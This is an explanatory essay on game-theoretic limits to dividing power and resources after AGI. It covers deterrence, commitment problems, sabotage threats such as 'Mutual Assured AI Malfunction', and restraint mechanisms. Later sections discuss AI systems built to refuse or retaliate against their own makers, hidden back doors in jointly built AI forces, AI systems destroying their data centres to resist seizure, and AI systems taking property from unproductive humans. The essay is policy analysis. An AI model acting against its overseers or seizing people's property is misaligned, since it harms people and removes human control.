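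Call the yearly payoff from keeping the deal *c*, the one-time payoff from cheating *D*, and the yearly payoff afterwards *P*. Let δ be the weight a power puts on the next year, so that a unit next year is worth δ units now. Keeping the deal forever is worth *c* / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth *D* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*D* − *c*) / (*D* − *P*).

The threshold is 30/60, or 0.5. A power with a weight of 0.95 is well above it, so it values keeping the deal at 1,000 units and cheating at only 460. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. With two years of conflict followed by a return to the old terms, this power would still lose more than the 30 units it gains by cheating.

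Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If a power can cheat for *k* years before the other notices, δ^*k*, rather than δ, has to reach the threshold. With a weight of 0.95, the deal survives a delay of 13 years but not one of 14. News from Gliese 581 takes 20 years to reach Earth, so the same two powers couldn't rely on this deal across that distance.

Equally powerful parties also find it harder to keep an unequal division. If one power got 70 units and the other 30, the second would keep the deal only if it gave the next year a weight of at least 0.83. A party that does better after the deal collapses than under it won't keep the deal, however patient it is. For example, the company that could get 60 units by refusing a deal has a *P* of 60, so it wouldn't keep to an equal share of 50.

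### When cheating once is enough

The same thing happens if cheating wins permanent control, because the cheat then gets 100 units every year and nobody is left to punish it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

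An attempt to take control might fail. Suppose failure leaves the cheat with 20 units a year. A very patient power that values every unit equally will then try if its chance of success is above 37.5%. A similarly patient power with logarithmic utility will try only if the chance is above 57%.

Peace is also harder to keep when whoever attacks first has an advantage. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 yearly units, and the winner would keep the other 80.

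| Attacker's chance of winning | What each side expects from attacking first | Splits that neither side would attack to change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | From 40 / 60 to 60 / 40 |
| 60% | 48 | From 48 / 52 to 52 / 48 |
| 70% | 56 | None |

In the middle row, only a nearly equal split is safe. In the last row, both sides would still prefer 50 units in peace to an even chance of winning a war, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many real wars. Even in July 1914, European leaders, who greatly valued striking first, didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

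### Why a growing power can't promise to keep today's terms

Suppose there is no advantage in attacking first, but one power is about to become stronger. Its chance of winning a war is 50% this year and will be 80% from next year on. It can then expect 64 units a year from fighting, so it will demand at least that much, leaving its rival at most 36. But the rival can expect 40 a year by fighting now.

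The growing power would like to promise its rival better terms, since a war would hurt both. But the rival knows that the growing power will have every reason to break that promise next year. The most it can do is give up all 100 units this year. Peace would then be worth 784 units to a rival that values each year at 0.95 times the year before, but war would be worth 800. The rival attacks because of this *commitment problem*, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

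Powell's general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power during one period is larger than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Here the growing power's expected payoff from war rises by 24 units a year, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose only to 70%, the shift would be 16 units and the powers could stay at peace. They could also stay at peace if the full shift took ten years, because the growing power could compensate its rival along the way.

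AGI might bring the kind of large, sudden shift that causes trouble. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions this, partly because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction. It adds that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research.

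A division can also fail without a war. The chips, power stations and launch sites that the parties divide are themselves a source of strength. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side slightly stronger, so it can demand a little more next time. Because no single demand is worth fighting over, an equal split can gradually disappear through a series of small concessions.

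### Growing in step

One remedy is to prevent the sudden shift. Forethought suggests that the powers grow at the same pace and punish small violations before anyone gets far ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals in a similar way, using satellites and later on-site inspections to check each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited their defences, so that both stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

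AI progress is harder to inspect than missiles, because a power might gain a decisive advantage through secret work. An AI developer could open its laboratories to prove it had no such advantage, but that might show its rivals how to catch up. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, since that would have made the plan less likely to work.

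The powers could instead stop before the dangerous stage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage. But each state would still have to know whether the other had stopped.

### Threatening each other's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The attacks could start with covert sabotage and escalate to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival built an insurmountable lead. On this view, states will probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the task is to make those threats stabilising.

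States would need to know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that stage to last months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win states the right to inspect each other, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

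MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the two-power example, a short delay is a weak deterrent. A power that bids for control might get 20 units a year while its rival holds it back, and 100 a year after it succeeds. If it values every unit equally and counts each year 0.95 times as much as the year before, sabotage must delay it by more than 19 years to make the attempt unprofitable. With logarithmic utility, about 11 years would be enough.

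*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects become very resistant to sabotage, only missile threats will remain. Those are the threats a nuclear-armed rival is least likely to believe.

### AI systems that hold their makers to the deal

A power could also try to make itself unable to cheat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Spending money to show good faith doesn't work, because a government that plans to dominate has even more reason to spend money to keep its rivals patient.

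A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack, even if their own government orders it. Rivals would need to verify that every known system would refuse and that no secret ones existed. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The systems would also have to refuse to help build successors without the same restriction. An invention they produced for peaceful purposes might still be used as a weapon.

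Forethought considers systems that would retaliate automatically, or damage their own maker's assets, if the maker broke the deal. Such systems would make the threat believable even if carrying it out no longer helped anyone. But the other side would still have to check that they worked as described.

Patell and Guest also suggest leaving valuable property with a third party, which would keep it if the owner cheated. For example, a country could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the owner could gain by cheating. In the two-power example, permanent control would bring a power an extra 50 units a year, worth 1,000 units in total at a weight of 0.95. That equals ten years of the two powers' combined output. The owner might also use its new strength to take the deposit back, though it would have to strike both its rival and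 the place holding the chips before anyone could destroy the chips.

Weaker measures could still prevent a war. Rivals may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether America would use it to destroy them. In the commitment example, the declining power fights if it expects a shift of 24 units but not if it expects 16. Partial reassurance might reduce the shift rivals expect by enough that they don't fight.

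### Joint forces, merged functions and fixed terms

A jointly built force would enforce the division, as the nightwatchman would, but equal parties could create it without a superior power already in place. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, warns that a less skilled party might be unable to find a back door the other had hidden in such a system. The remedy therefore works best between parties with similar technical ability, who least need protection from each other.

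The powers could also merge some functions so that neither could manage well alone. Early members of what became the European Union combined their trade policy and competition rules, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI together. Merging lowers *P*, the payoff after a collapse, only while each side's contribution is hard to replace, and advanced AI is likely to make replacements easier to build.

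Fixed terms limit the harm from a bad agreement, but they also weaken each side's reason to comply. In a known final year, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each can foresee this the year before, so neither has a reason to hold back then either. By the same reasoning, cooperation can unravel back to the first year. An uncertain end date weakens the reason to comply less. If the deal has a 10% chance of ending each year, whatever the parties do, the weight on the next year falls from 0.95 to about 0.86, still far above the 0.5 that the deal requires.

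### Off-switches instead of strikes

Ordinary people can't sabotage a superpower's data centres, but they might be able to use the off-switches that Trammell and Ho describe.

Suppose members of the public own 30 of an economy's 100 machines, each of which makes 1 unit a year, and the companies that run the machines stop paying them. The owners can switch their machines off, leaving the companies without the 30 units a year they would otherwise steal. Unlike strikers, who give up wages, owners whose payments have already stopped lose nothing by carrying out this threat. They also need less coordination than strikers, because each switch stops a machine no matter what other owners do.

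However, the companies could build new machines without switches. If the economy doubled five times and the public kept only its original 30 machines, its share would fall from 30% to less than 1%. The switches would still protect those machines, but they would give the public almost no influence over anything else. The law would therefore have to require that people keep receiving new machines with switches, and the public would need some other leverage to make the government enforce it.

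The companies might also disable the switches before they stopped paying. In the AXRP interview, Assadi discusses a similar threat, in which AI systems facing seizure blow up their own data centre, and argues that computers are easy to break. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that people would invest more in protecting computers as they became more valuable. A flaw shared by all the switches would be worse, since a single hacker could use it to stop every machine or disable every switch.

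### The fear of being next

Assadi hopes owners will protect each other even if some are weak. The property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and could easily win a war against Alaska. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because total confiscation would destroy trust in property everywhere. After the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and most of its land, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

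He applies this argument to AI systems that own property. They would leave human property alone, even if people did no useful work, because each system would fear that its own property might be taken next.

This fear could protect small holdings well, and it could protect a modest minimum more easily than equal shares. Suppose the poorest half of owners hold 5% of all wealth. Taking it would make the others about 5% richer. If the others value each year 5% less than the one before, an extra 0.3% yearly risk of losing everything would cancel that gain. If everyone's holdings were equal, taking the holdings of half the owners would double the others' wealth, and the extra risk would have to exceed 5% a year to deter them.

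But the fear exists only if those who take the property think they could be next. Filan objects that AI systems could take property from everyone who does nothing useful and spare everyone who does. Assadi replies that today's useful systems will also become obsolete, so they won't want to set that precedent. Even systems that never expect to become obsolete may need the work of weaker ones, which could go on strike. Filan points out that the strongest systems might replace those workers with copies of themselves.

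Assadi's reply is more convincing for some owners than for others. After AGI, a billionaire who only owns shares will be as unproductive as someone with a single share, and so has a good reason to defend small shareholders. The people or AI systems that control the machines and weapons have much less to fear. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else, or if some AI systems can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules.

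Assadi's historical examples support the same conclusion. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land in the 1830s. Assadi describes the harm to the United States as coming from other tribes, which trusted its offers less and fought worse wars with it. He doesn't report that white landowners began to fear for their own farms. In Tasmania, British colonists took everything from people whose cooperation they didn't need. When the victims are obviously set apart from everyone else, other owners may not fear the same treatment, so the poorest are safe only if stronger owners think their own rights depend on the same rule.

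### A few powers or billions of people

A balance works best among a few parties of similar strength. With five powers, only ten pairs have to watch each other, and each power is large enough to notice a violation and punish it. With eight billion people, there are about 32 quintillion pairs, and if someone seized a stranger's share, most people would leave it to others to punish the thief.

Even among a few powers, the balance supports equal shares only if their strength is roughly equal, because a power that expects to get more than an equal share by going to war will reject an equal share.

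Equality between powers also does not guarantee anything to the people who live under them, because the balance gives neither government a reason to object to how the other divides its half.
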